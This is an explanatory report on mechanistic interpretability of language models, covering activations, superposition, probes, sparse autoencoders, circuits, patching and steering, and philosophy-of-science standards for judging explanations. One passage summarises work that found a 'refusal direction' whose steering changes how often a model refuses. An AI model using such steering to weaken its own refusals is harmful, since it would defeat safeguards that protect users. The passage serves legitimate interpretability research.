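# Novel predictions and practical payoffs as tests of mechanistic interpretability

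## What does mechanistic interpretability study, and with what tools?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a trained neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Most current work concerns large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The field exists because developers do not write the procedures that these networks follow. They choose an architecture, training data and a training method, and training adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well. The finished network comes with no description of how it works. Ordinary testing records what a network does on a set of inputs, while researchers in mechanistic interpretability measure the numbers between input and output and try to establish what they do.

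*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to accomplish some other practical goal. Researchers in the field have thus set prediction and practical use as their own standards of success.

### How a transformer turns text into activations

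Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a learned list of numbers, or vector, called its embedding. The prompt "The Colosseum is in" becomes a short sequence of vectors, each typically thousands of numbers long. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the likeliest continuation, which here should be "Rome".

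The running vector at each position is the residual stream. A layer does not replace it but adds to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out (leaving aside a rescaling step):

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, the residual stream is the original embedding plus everything that earlier components have added, so researchers can ask what a single component contributed.

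Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream at the query's position. A head might carry information about the landmark from "Colosseum" to "in" this way, so that the model can use it there to predict the next word.

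The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (the original transformer sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. Each number between the two matrices is a neuron. Heads mostly move information between positions, while MLPs often transform it or supply stored facts.

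The entries of all these matrices are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so they change with every prompt. Anyone with a copy of the model can record both exactly.

### Features, directions and superposition

Complete access to a model's numbers is not enough to understand it, because the numbers have no labels. Researchers first tried to label neurons one by one, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active both for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars.

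Researchers therefore moved from neurons to features. A feature is a property of the input or task that the network represents internally, such as the text being in Italian. Researchers usually work on the assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction, or vector, in the space of activations, and that they can read or change the feature along that direction. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary network of three neurons. Its average activations over many texts about cats might be (0.8, 0, 0.35). No single neuron represents cats, but an activation that points in that direction suggests the text is about cats.

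Representing features as directions could also let a network hold more features than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that large language models can produce facts about people who are only slightly well known, and that there are presumably more such people than neurons in the models. The superposition hypothesis is that networks fit in the extra features by giving them overlapping directions.

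Their toy model shows how this can work. It squeezes a list of feature values f into a shorter activation x and then tries to recover the list:

x = Wf, f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training reduces the squared error between f and f′, with more weight on more important features. For example, an activation of only two numbers can represent five features. Each feature gets an arrow in a plane, and since five arrows in a plane cannot all be at right angles to one another, suppose they are spread evenly, 72 degrees apart. When only feature 1 is active, the raw readout is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A bias b of −0.31, followed by ReLU, removes all four false readings, and slightly longer arrows make up for what feature 1 loses. But if features 1 and 3 are active together, their arrows largely cancel, and the readout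 is zero for both and positive for feature 2, which lies between them. The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

The claim that real language models represent more features than they have neurons remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons.

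### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a network's activations:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, w a direction and b a threshold term. A researcher collects activations from labelled examples, such as texts about cats and texts about other things, and fits w and b so that the score is positive for the cat texts and negative for the others. With the imaginary cat direction as w and b = −0.5, the activation (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) scores 0.36 and counts as "cat", while (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) scores −0.35 and does not.

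A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller model that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary by minimising two terms together:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the distance between the activation x and its rebuilt version x̂. The second is a penalty on the coefficients z, the amounts of each dictionary direction in the sum. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

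The five arrows in the plane show why the penalty matters. An activation equal to one unit of arrow 2 also equals about 1.6 units of arrow 1 plus 1.6 units of arrow 3. Both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty is 1 for the first and about 3.2 for the second, so training favours the first, which is the true one in this example. In a real model, nobody knows the true list. The SAE returns directions without names, and people or other language models then label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Each label is a guess about what the direction represents and needs to be tested.

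### Circuits

Features describe what a network represents. A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out a particular behaviour. It describes how the network gets from one representation to the next. The standard example is a circuit for continuing repeated sequences. After A B C A B, a good guess is C, because C followed B the last time.

In a small transformer with two layers and no MLPs, two kinds of attention head together produce that guess. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the stream at C also contains a trace of B. An induction head in the second layer, working at the final B, attends mostly to the position with that trace. It reads C from that position and raises C's logit. Barez and colleagues describe the pair as sufficient for the behaviour in this small model, but say the mechanism in larger models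 is more complex.

### Interventions: ablation, patching and steering

A circuit diagram is a causal claim about a network. Researchers test it with interventions, which are deliberate changes to the network's internals.

Ablation is the bluntest tool. The researcher overwrites a component's activations with zeros, or with their average over many inputs, and checks whether the behaviour breaks. This can make an important component look unimportant, because other components may compensate for its loss. For example, when a model completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", certain attention heads copy the name to the end of the sentence. When researchers ablated one of them, a backup head that had been doing little took over some of the copying. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a measurement in which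 such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces activations with ones from another prompt instead of wiping them out. The procedure, in Heimersheim and Nanda's example, runs as follows:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the activations of one component with the saved ones.
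3. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for the other components.

The two prompts share their language, grammar and type of question, so a shift in the answer points to components that process the landmark. A different pair of prompts would pick out different components. For example, patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate the components that track language.

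A component can be essential to a behaviour even if patching it leaves the output unchanged. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, gives the rule that an unchanged output means the relevant information was somewhere else, but Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit for which that rule fails. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the logit for "Prize". Patching the head's output from "Nobel Peace" into a run on random words has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. Patching in the other direction, from random words into "Nobel Peace", breaks the behaviour and so shows that the circuit needs the head. The first experiment tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, the second tests whether it is necessary to maintain it, and neither result implies the other.

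Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs:

new x = x + αv

Steering adds a vector v, multiplied by a number α that sets the strength, to a model's activations. A common way to get v is to subtract one average activation from another. Arditi and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Barez and colleagues, took the average over prompts that a model refused and subtracted the average over prompts it complied with. Moving activations along the resulting direction strongly changed how often the model refused. This is good evidence that the direction influences refusal but weak evidence about how refusal works, because moving activations along one direction can affect several features at once.

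### Why a probe cannot show that a network uses what it contains

Probes take little compute and are often accurate, but a high score does not prove that the network relies on the property in question. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. They then trained a probe to tell past from present on new sentences. It was right 81.04% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A probe of a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data, with mixed tenses, was right 81.14% of the time.

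The networks encoded the information whether or not it was useful for the task. Much of it came from the pretrained word vectors they started with. In a further experiment, replacing those vectors with random ones cut the probe's accuracy on the same type of network from about 78% to 63%. These were older recurrent networks and the probe was a small nonlinear one, but the same reasoning applies to other networks and probes. A probe establishes that activations correlate with a property, but not what the rest of the network does with those activations.

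Testing whether a network uses the information a probe detects requires an intervention. One method, amnesic probing, subtracts the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction w, then runs the rest of the network. If performance drops, the network was probably using the information, provided that the subtraction did not damage something else. If nothing changes, the result is inconclusive, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. Researchers can also patch only the part of the activation along w from one input to another and see whether the output changes accordingly. They often combine these tools. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes work by Marks and Tegmark that used patching to locate where the language model LLaMA-2 represents whether a statement is true, and probes to study the representations there.

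### An unsettled standard for explanations

Mechanistic interpretability has many methods, but it is much less clear what a finished explanation looks like. This is why the field's maturity is in question, which is a separate issue from whether its tools work better than simpler ones.

Researchers disagree even about basic terms such as "feature". Bereska and Gavves define a feature as a unit that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, but they also give a rival definition, that features are whatever a network would assign to single neurons if it had enough of them. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be causally relevant to the concept it stands for. Surveys also differ on which methods belong to mechanistic interpretability. Bereska and Gavves include probing, while Barez and colleagues exclude it unless an intervention backs it up.

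Standards of success differ too. Researchers score SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity, circuits by how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering directions by how much behaviour changes, so the three are hard to compare even when they serve the same purpose. A circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and Barez and colleagues estimate that one typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. That is not enough for researchers of the "ambitious" school, who want a complete account of the network's algorithms because the unexplained part could hide a danger. Those of the "pragmatic" school accept any result that helps with a concrete safety problem, even without a full explanation, so they would count a steering direction that reliably changes one behaviour as a success.

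In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn described a field as preparadigmatic while its members still disagree about its basic concepts, its methods and what counts as a solved problem. Once researchers share a paradigm, they can take the foundations for granted and work on puzzles within it, which Kuhn called normal science. Bereska and Gavves (2024) described mechanistic interpretability as preparadigmatic and cited the elusive notion of a feature as a sign of this. Barez and colleagues (2026) do not use Kuhn's term, but they list agreed evaluation protocols and benchmarks among the things the field needs before its results can build on one another.

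## What makes a prediction or a payoff a real test?

A prediction about a network can come true even if the explanation behind it is wrong, and a tool can work for reasons its makers don't understand. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1840s about which successes count as evidence, and their answers help set a standard for mechanistic interpretability.

### Predictions that could fail

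In *Science*, a lecture on what separates science from pseudoscience, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) recalled telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler immediately used the theory to explain the case, although he had never seen the child. Popper came to regard this ease as a weakness. On Adler's theory, a man who drowns a child may need to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and a man who dies trying to save one may need to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue. Because the theory could explain any behaviour, no behaviour could be evidence for it.

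Popper contrasted this with Einstein's theory of gravity, which implies that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars that appear close to the sun should look slightly shifted away from it. Astronomers can photograph such stars only during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's 1919 expeditions photographed them and found the shift. Its absence would have refuted the theory. Popper added in a footnote that classical physics can yield about half of the effect, so the size of the shift mattered too.

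A risky prediction is one that would probably fail if the explanation behind it were false. The claim that an attention head "is involved in" arithmetic carries little risk, because almost any experimental result is compatible with it. It is much riskier to claim that ablating the head will ruin the model's addition but leave its subtraction intact.

Scientists can usually rescue a theory from a failed prediction by changing a secondary assumption. Imre Lakatos, who built on Popper's approach, therefore judged whole research programmes over time. A programme has a hard core of claims that its members keep and a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, he accepts a new theory only if it leads to the discovery of novel facts. His example in *falsificationism falsified* (2005) is Newtonian physics, which Edmond Halley used to predict the return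 of a comet that came back on schedule after both he and Newton had died. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its revisions lead to discoveries like this, and degenerating if its members only patch it after each failure.

The idea that networks represent features as directions works like what Lakatos called a hard core in mechanistic interpretability. In *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, Jang recounts the finding that a language model arranges the days of the week in a circle. A circle does not fit along one direction, but researchers can keep the core by allowing features with several dimensions. By Lakatos's standard, this is progress only if the revised account also leads to something new.

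### How a known fact can test a theory

Popper and Lakatos counted a fact as novel only if, when the theory appeared, nobody knew it or people expected the opposite. This makes the strength of evidence depend on when the fact was discovered. Astronomers knew before Einstein's theory that Mercury's orbit slowly rotates in a way that Newton's theory did not readily explain. Einstein's theory explained it, and the philosopher Elie Zahar argued in 1973 that this counted in the theory's favour because Einstein had not used the fact to construct it. Philosophers call this use-novelty. In this report, a prediction is likewise novel if nobody used the result of its test to construct the explanation that implies it.

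The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) summarises John Worrall's explanation of why it matters whether scientists used the evidence to build the theory. A theory often has a core claim and free parameters, quantities that the core leaves open. The wave theory of light, for example, does not fix the wavelength of sodium light, but physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. If light is a wave, those bands support a particular wavelength. They do not support the wave theory itself, because the physicists chose the wavelength to match them. Once the wavelength is fixed, an experiment with a single slit can test the theory.

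Circuits have free parameters too. Suppose a researcher selects ten attention heads because together they reproduce a model's answers on 100 prompts. This success is weak evidence for an explanation of what each head does, since the researcher chose the heads to achieve it. A better test would keep the heads and the explanation fixed and use a different kind of prompt. Without such a test, the explanation remains post hoc, meaning it was fitted to known behaviour and not tested on anything further.

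Critics object that use-novelty makes the support a fact gives a theory depend on the private thoughts of the theory's author. Worrall replies that the support depends on whether the author needed the fact to arrive at the theory, which others can work out from the reasoning.

### Severe tests and the arithmetic of evidence

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, considers a test more severe the less likely a hypothesis would be to pass it if the hypothesis were false. Her account explains why it is sometimes harmless to use the same data to form a hypothesis and to test it. If a teacher averages a class's exam scores and gets 1,100, that figure comes entirely from the scores, but it would be very unlikely to fit them if it were wrong.

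Bayes' rule turns this idea into a calculation:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the explanation is true ÷ probability if it is false)

Suppose an explanation has a 20% probability of being true, or odds of 1:4, and implies a result that has a 90% probability if the explanation is true and 10% if it is false. The result is nine times as likely if the explanation is true, so observing it multiplies the odds by nine, to 9:4, or 69%. Failing to observe it divides the odds by nine, to 1:36, or just under 3%. Even an impressive result leaves the odds at 1:4 if it is equally likely whether the explanation is true or false.

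Searching through many candidates can make a risky prediction safe. Mayo discusses a study that compared so many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting that some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. Similarly, suppose a researcher tests 20 attention heads in a network, each with an independent 0.1 chance of showing the expected effect by luck. The chance of at least one lucky hit is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. Even if a true explanation guaranteed a hit, finding one would raise the explanation's probability only from 20% to about 22%. A reader who sees only the successful head would mistake this for the ninefold update.

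### Does it matter which came first?

The opposing view holds that prediction has no special weight over accommodation, the fitting of a theory to known facts, mainly because Bayes' rule has no term for the date of a result. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that successful predictions were suited to "impress the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it. That reason provides the support that others credit to the prediction, so a lucky guess gets no extra support from being made before the data are seen.

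Colin Howson gave a counterexample to the claim that a theory gets no support from data its author built it to fit. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and uses the share of black tickets drawn to estimate the share in the urn. The data support this estimate very well, even though it was built to fit them. Finnur Dellsén even argues that accommodation, or fitting a theory to known data, has an advantage over prediction, because scientists are less likely to have manipulated data that they did not predict.

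Patrick Maher replied with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person about the last toss, although both predict heads. A guesser would get 99 tosses right with a probability of (1/2)⁹⁹, so the second person almost certainly has a reliable method. Marc Lange pointed out that the difference largely disappears if the tosses alternate between heads and tails, since anyone can then see the pattern. In his view, successful predictions matter because they are a sign that the parts of a theory belong together.

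Other replies concern the temptations of accommodation. Peter Lipton argued that scientists who must fit an awkward fact may fudge, as chemists did when they gave phlogiston, the supposed substance of fire, a negative weight. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober worried about overfitting, in which a theory follows the noise in its data. They used a score by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike that estimates how well a model will predict new data:

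score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version) − number of adjustable parameters

Anyone who can compute this score doesn't need to ask whether the theory or the data came first. Without the score, a record of successful predictions is a useful sign that the theory does not overfit.

This weaker case for prediction is more convincing, and it applies well to interpretability. Readers of a paper rarely know how many heads, prompts or feature labels its authors tried, so they cannot correct for that search. Fixing a prediction in advance removes most of this problem, but it does not prove the explanation true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics cite Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, as a false theory with novel successes.

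### Explanatory virtues

Prediction is one of several qualities that make an explanation credible. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) list these qualities for mechanistic interpretability, where two groups have published incompatible explanations of the same model. They call the qualities explanatory virtues and argue that each makes an explanation more likely to be true.

Their framework separates accuracy from fruitfulness. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation gives to the data its authors fitted it to, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data they did not have. Machine learning researchers draw the same line between performance on training data and on held-out test data. Another virtue, taken from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary:

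hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit would raise this value. The formula has the same form as Akaike's score, and both penalise adding parts to an explanation until it fits.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this standard to criticise sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They argue that some SAE features have little effect on the network's output, so their values are effectively free parameters, and that researchers often enlarge the dictionary without a clear justification. They also criticise circuit research for mostly explaining one behaviour at a time, with few general laws about which circuits to expect in a network.

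They also count pragmatic utility, an explanation's usefulness for some further task, as a kind of fruitfulness. This puts prediction and practical payoff in the same category, but linking usefulness to truth requires a separate argument.

### When does practical success count as evidence?

The philosopher Ian Hacking made the best-known case for that link in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). He described physicists searching for particles with a fraction of an electron's charge. They changed the charge on a small metal ball by spraying it with electrons or their positive counterparts, positrons. Hacking concluded that electrons are real, because scientists who can reliably use something to produce effects elsewhere have good reason to believe it exists. His argument gives much less support to any particular theory about the things scientists manipulate than to the existence of those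 things.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, similarly expect knowledge of a network's organisation to bring better prediction and control. They cite CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can mistake an apple for a phone if the apple has a paper label reading "phone". Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and words, which makes the error easy to understand. The error is stronger evidence for this explanation if the researchers found the neurons first and inferred that labels would mislead the model, because it then confirmed a novel prediction. If they looked for such neurons because of the error, they need a further test.

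Practical success is weak evidence for an explanation when the tool would probably have worked even if the explanation were false. Jang points out that people built steam engines before thermodynamics, used vaccines before germ theory and bred animals selectively before Mendel's genetics. Suppose a researcher explains how a model refuses requests and derives a steering vector from the explanation. Suppose also that the vector has a 90% chance of changing refusals if the explanation is true and an 80% chance if it is false, because many vectors disturb refusal. If the explanation initially had a 20% chance of being true, success raises that to only about 22%.

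Many uses also require much less than a correct explanation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. A monitor that flags harmful requests can be valuable without either kind of faithfulness. A practical payoff is a result that lets someone do something better than they could by other available means. Such a payoff is valuable in itself, but it supports the explanation only if a false one would probably not have delivered it.

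### Does the field have a paradigm?

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey (2025) argues that the field inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with artificial networks. He rejects the common view that the field does not yet have a paradigm in Kuhn's sense. The idea of representations spread over many neurons came from those earlier fields, and ablation has counterparts in experiments that burn or cool parts of a brain.

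Within that paradigm, Sharkey sees two "waves". In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers tried to show that networks contain interpretable structure, until neurons with several unrelated meanings undermined the approach. The second began in 2022 with work on superposition and turned to SAEs. It also accumulated anomalies, as researchers could not agree on what a feature is, larger SAEs split features into ever finer ones, and practical results were mixed. Sharkey thought a crisis had begun by June 2025, after a Google DeepMind team found SAEs disappointing in practical use.

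Sharkey's tentative remedy is parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights, instead of its activations, into components that each do one job. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should not affect answers about anything else. Sharkey said that the method had so far resolved the anomalies only in theory, and that he and his colleagues had designed it mainly to resolve them. Doing so would therefore be accommodation, and Lakatos would also ask for novel predictions. In a comment on the post, Adam Shai doubted that the move from activations to parameters was fundamental, and showed that much of the argument still read well with "activation" in place of "parameter".

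*mech interp lacks good paradigms*, an essay from 2024, takes the opposite view. It recalls a thought experiment in which researchers study a microprocessor by damaging its parts, as neuroscientists do with brains, and fail to discover how it works. The two positions are closer than they look, because Sharkey admits that his answer depends on treating the field as a branch of neuroscience, and that it might count as preparadigmatic within machine learning. He also says that computational neuroscience has made limited progress despite its paradigm. Having a paradigm therefore doesn't prove that a field is mature, and the field's record of tests and uses is better evidence.

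### Four questions for judging a case

Four questions help to judge that record:

1. *Did the researchers state the claim before the test?* Use-novelty matters more than timing, but outsiders can check a date more easily than a line of thought. A fact that was already known can still count if the researchers clearly did not need it to build their explanation.

2. *Would a black-box baseline have given the same answer?* This baseline is the best result obtainable from a model's inputs and outputs alone. If a model's past behaviour was enough to predict the result, the result was likely whether or not the account of its internals was right. In CLIP's case, anyone could have discovered the weakness by sticking labels on fruit, although Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed it.

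3. *Did others confirm it?* A second group that chooses its own prompts and models is unlikely to repeat the lucky choices of the first. Rerunning the original code on the original data can catch mistakes, but it leaves those choices in place.

4. *Did anyone act on it?* A developer might change its training data because of a finding, or a biologist might run an experiment that a network's features suggested. Such decisions show that someone outside the research team trusted the result enough to bear the cost of being wrong. They are evidence of a payoff only if the outcome was better than other available methods would have achieved.

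## How can an explanation of a network look right and be wrong?

An explanation can look right because it fits every example its author checked. Several groups have tested how strong this evidence is by applying interpretability methods to cases where the appealing explanation could not be true, such as networks with random weights. The methods often gave equally convincing results.

### Pictures that survive the loss of the network

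A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class, such as "bird", would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other methods process the gradient to get cleaner pictures. Guided Backpropagation, for example, discards negative values while tracing the score back through the network. Its maps are persuasive because they outline the object in the image.

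Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back. The plain gradient maps changed, as they should, but the Guided Backpropagation maps did not, and they still outlined the bird in a test photograph after all the learned weights had been replaced.

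In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had driven the decision. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network, produces very similar pictures.

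The mistake was to omit a null model, a version of the experiment in which there is nothing to find. Looking more closely at the maps would not have helped. Integrated gradients, another popular method, multiplies a form of the gradient by the image, so the bird remains visible even if the gradient is noise. After randomisation its maps still looked right, although their signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, no longer matched the originals.

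*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualifies the earlier result on Guided Backpropagation. The study used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed the test. When an image has only one object, a map of its edges looks much like a map of what matters, so comparison with a null model can also mislead if the images are badly chosen.

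### Interpretable features in a random transformer

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. Researchers often score them by automated interpretability, which measures how well a language model's label for a direction predicts which words activate it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) scored SAEs trained on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. For the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions largely overlapped. A control in which each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared scored near chance.

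A random transformer has learned nothing about language, but text has structure of its own, and some of it survives a random network. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where D holds the directions and z the amounts, most of them zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives:

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE can still find a sparse description. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks add sparse structure, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

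In later layers of the trained models, however, SAE directions responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of abstract features. In the random models, they mostly responded to one token or a few. The gap in scores between trained and random models was also larger for small models. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score does not prove that SAEs found something the network learned, not that SAEs find nothing in trained networks.

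Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. An SAE has a decoder, which holds the directions, and an encoder, which computes how active each one is. One baseline fixed the decoder at random values, another fixed the encoder, and a third kept each direction close to its random starting point. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 when used as probes, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 when used to edit what a model states. However, each baseline still trained part of the SAE, and the third had considerable room to learn because its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. The close scores are therefore better evidence that the tests are easy to pass than that SAEs learn nothing.

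Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four SAE designs they tried reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can thus reconstruct activations fairly well even if most of the directions it learns are wrong.

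### One neuron with several meanings

A label can also fail because its author looked at only one kind of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

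To see how common this was, annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Two annotators judged each set, and these are the shares in which both found a pattern:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

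On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons because BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and have something in common. Each dataset also fills its own region of the activation space, so the same direction seems to mean something different in a new dataset.

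Some directions kept a meaning across datasets. The researchers checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single dataset, it did for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed the pattern in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

A broader dataset reduces the risk but does not remove it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses the Pile, a mixture of many kinds of text, to describe neurons, and checks that each neuron's top examples come from at least two of those kinds. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still be misleading if it reached its highest activation in only one kind of text.

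### A patch that opens a new pathway

Interventions should catch such errors because they test what a network does with an activation. But an intervention can put the network in a state that no ordinary input produces, which makes the result poor evidence about how the network normally works.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values and outputs a weighted sum of them:

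hidden values = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The value h₃ carries the input to the output. The value h₁ also contains the input, but the output does not depend on h₁. The value h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

The network's hidden values are (1, 0, 1) when it runs on 1 and (5, 0, 5) when it runs on 5. We patch information from the second run into the first, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so the patch adds the average, 2, to both. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

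The patch takes information from h₁, which has no effect on the output, and uses it to activate h₂, a pathway the network never uses on its own. The output then changes exactly as it would if this direction had carried the input.

The researchers found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on the sentence about John, Mary and the bottle of milk, which should end in "Mary". Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used an optimisation method, distributed alignment search, to find a direction in that MLP that seemed to encode which name came first. They did the same in the residual stream, then measured how much patching along each direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of over 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

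| What the researchers patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole component | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is the part that does not affect later computation or, in the residual stream, the three main attention heads for the task. Removing it made little difference in the residual stream but eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect. Patching the whole MLP even strengthened the correct preference slightly. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

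In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended distributed alignment search, which they had developed. They objected that even h₃, the genuine direction in the toy network, fails the check. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8. If the vector is first scaled to length one, as is usual for patching, the output moves all the way to 5. But the misleading direction then passes too, because its remainder points the same way. The check therefore cannot separate the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial there, since a rotation of the hidden layer's coordinates puts the misleading direction in the genuine one's role.

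In GPT-2, Wu and colleagues found that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had measured preferences instead because several components often share a task, and three effects of this size would together change the answer. Both groups agree that the residual stream carries the information. Whether or not the MLP direction should be called an "illusion," its effect on the output is weak evidence that training put the information there, because patching a direction in a random MLP can have an even stronger effect.

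### Several explanations that pass the same tests

The dispute was hard to settle partly because a network can have more than one valid description. For example, different algorithms can determine whether exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and then rules out the case where both are. Another checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accepts either case. They give the same answer for all four possible inputs, so only a test of the intermediate steps could show which one a network uses.

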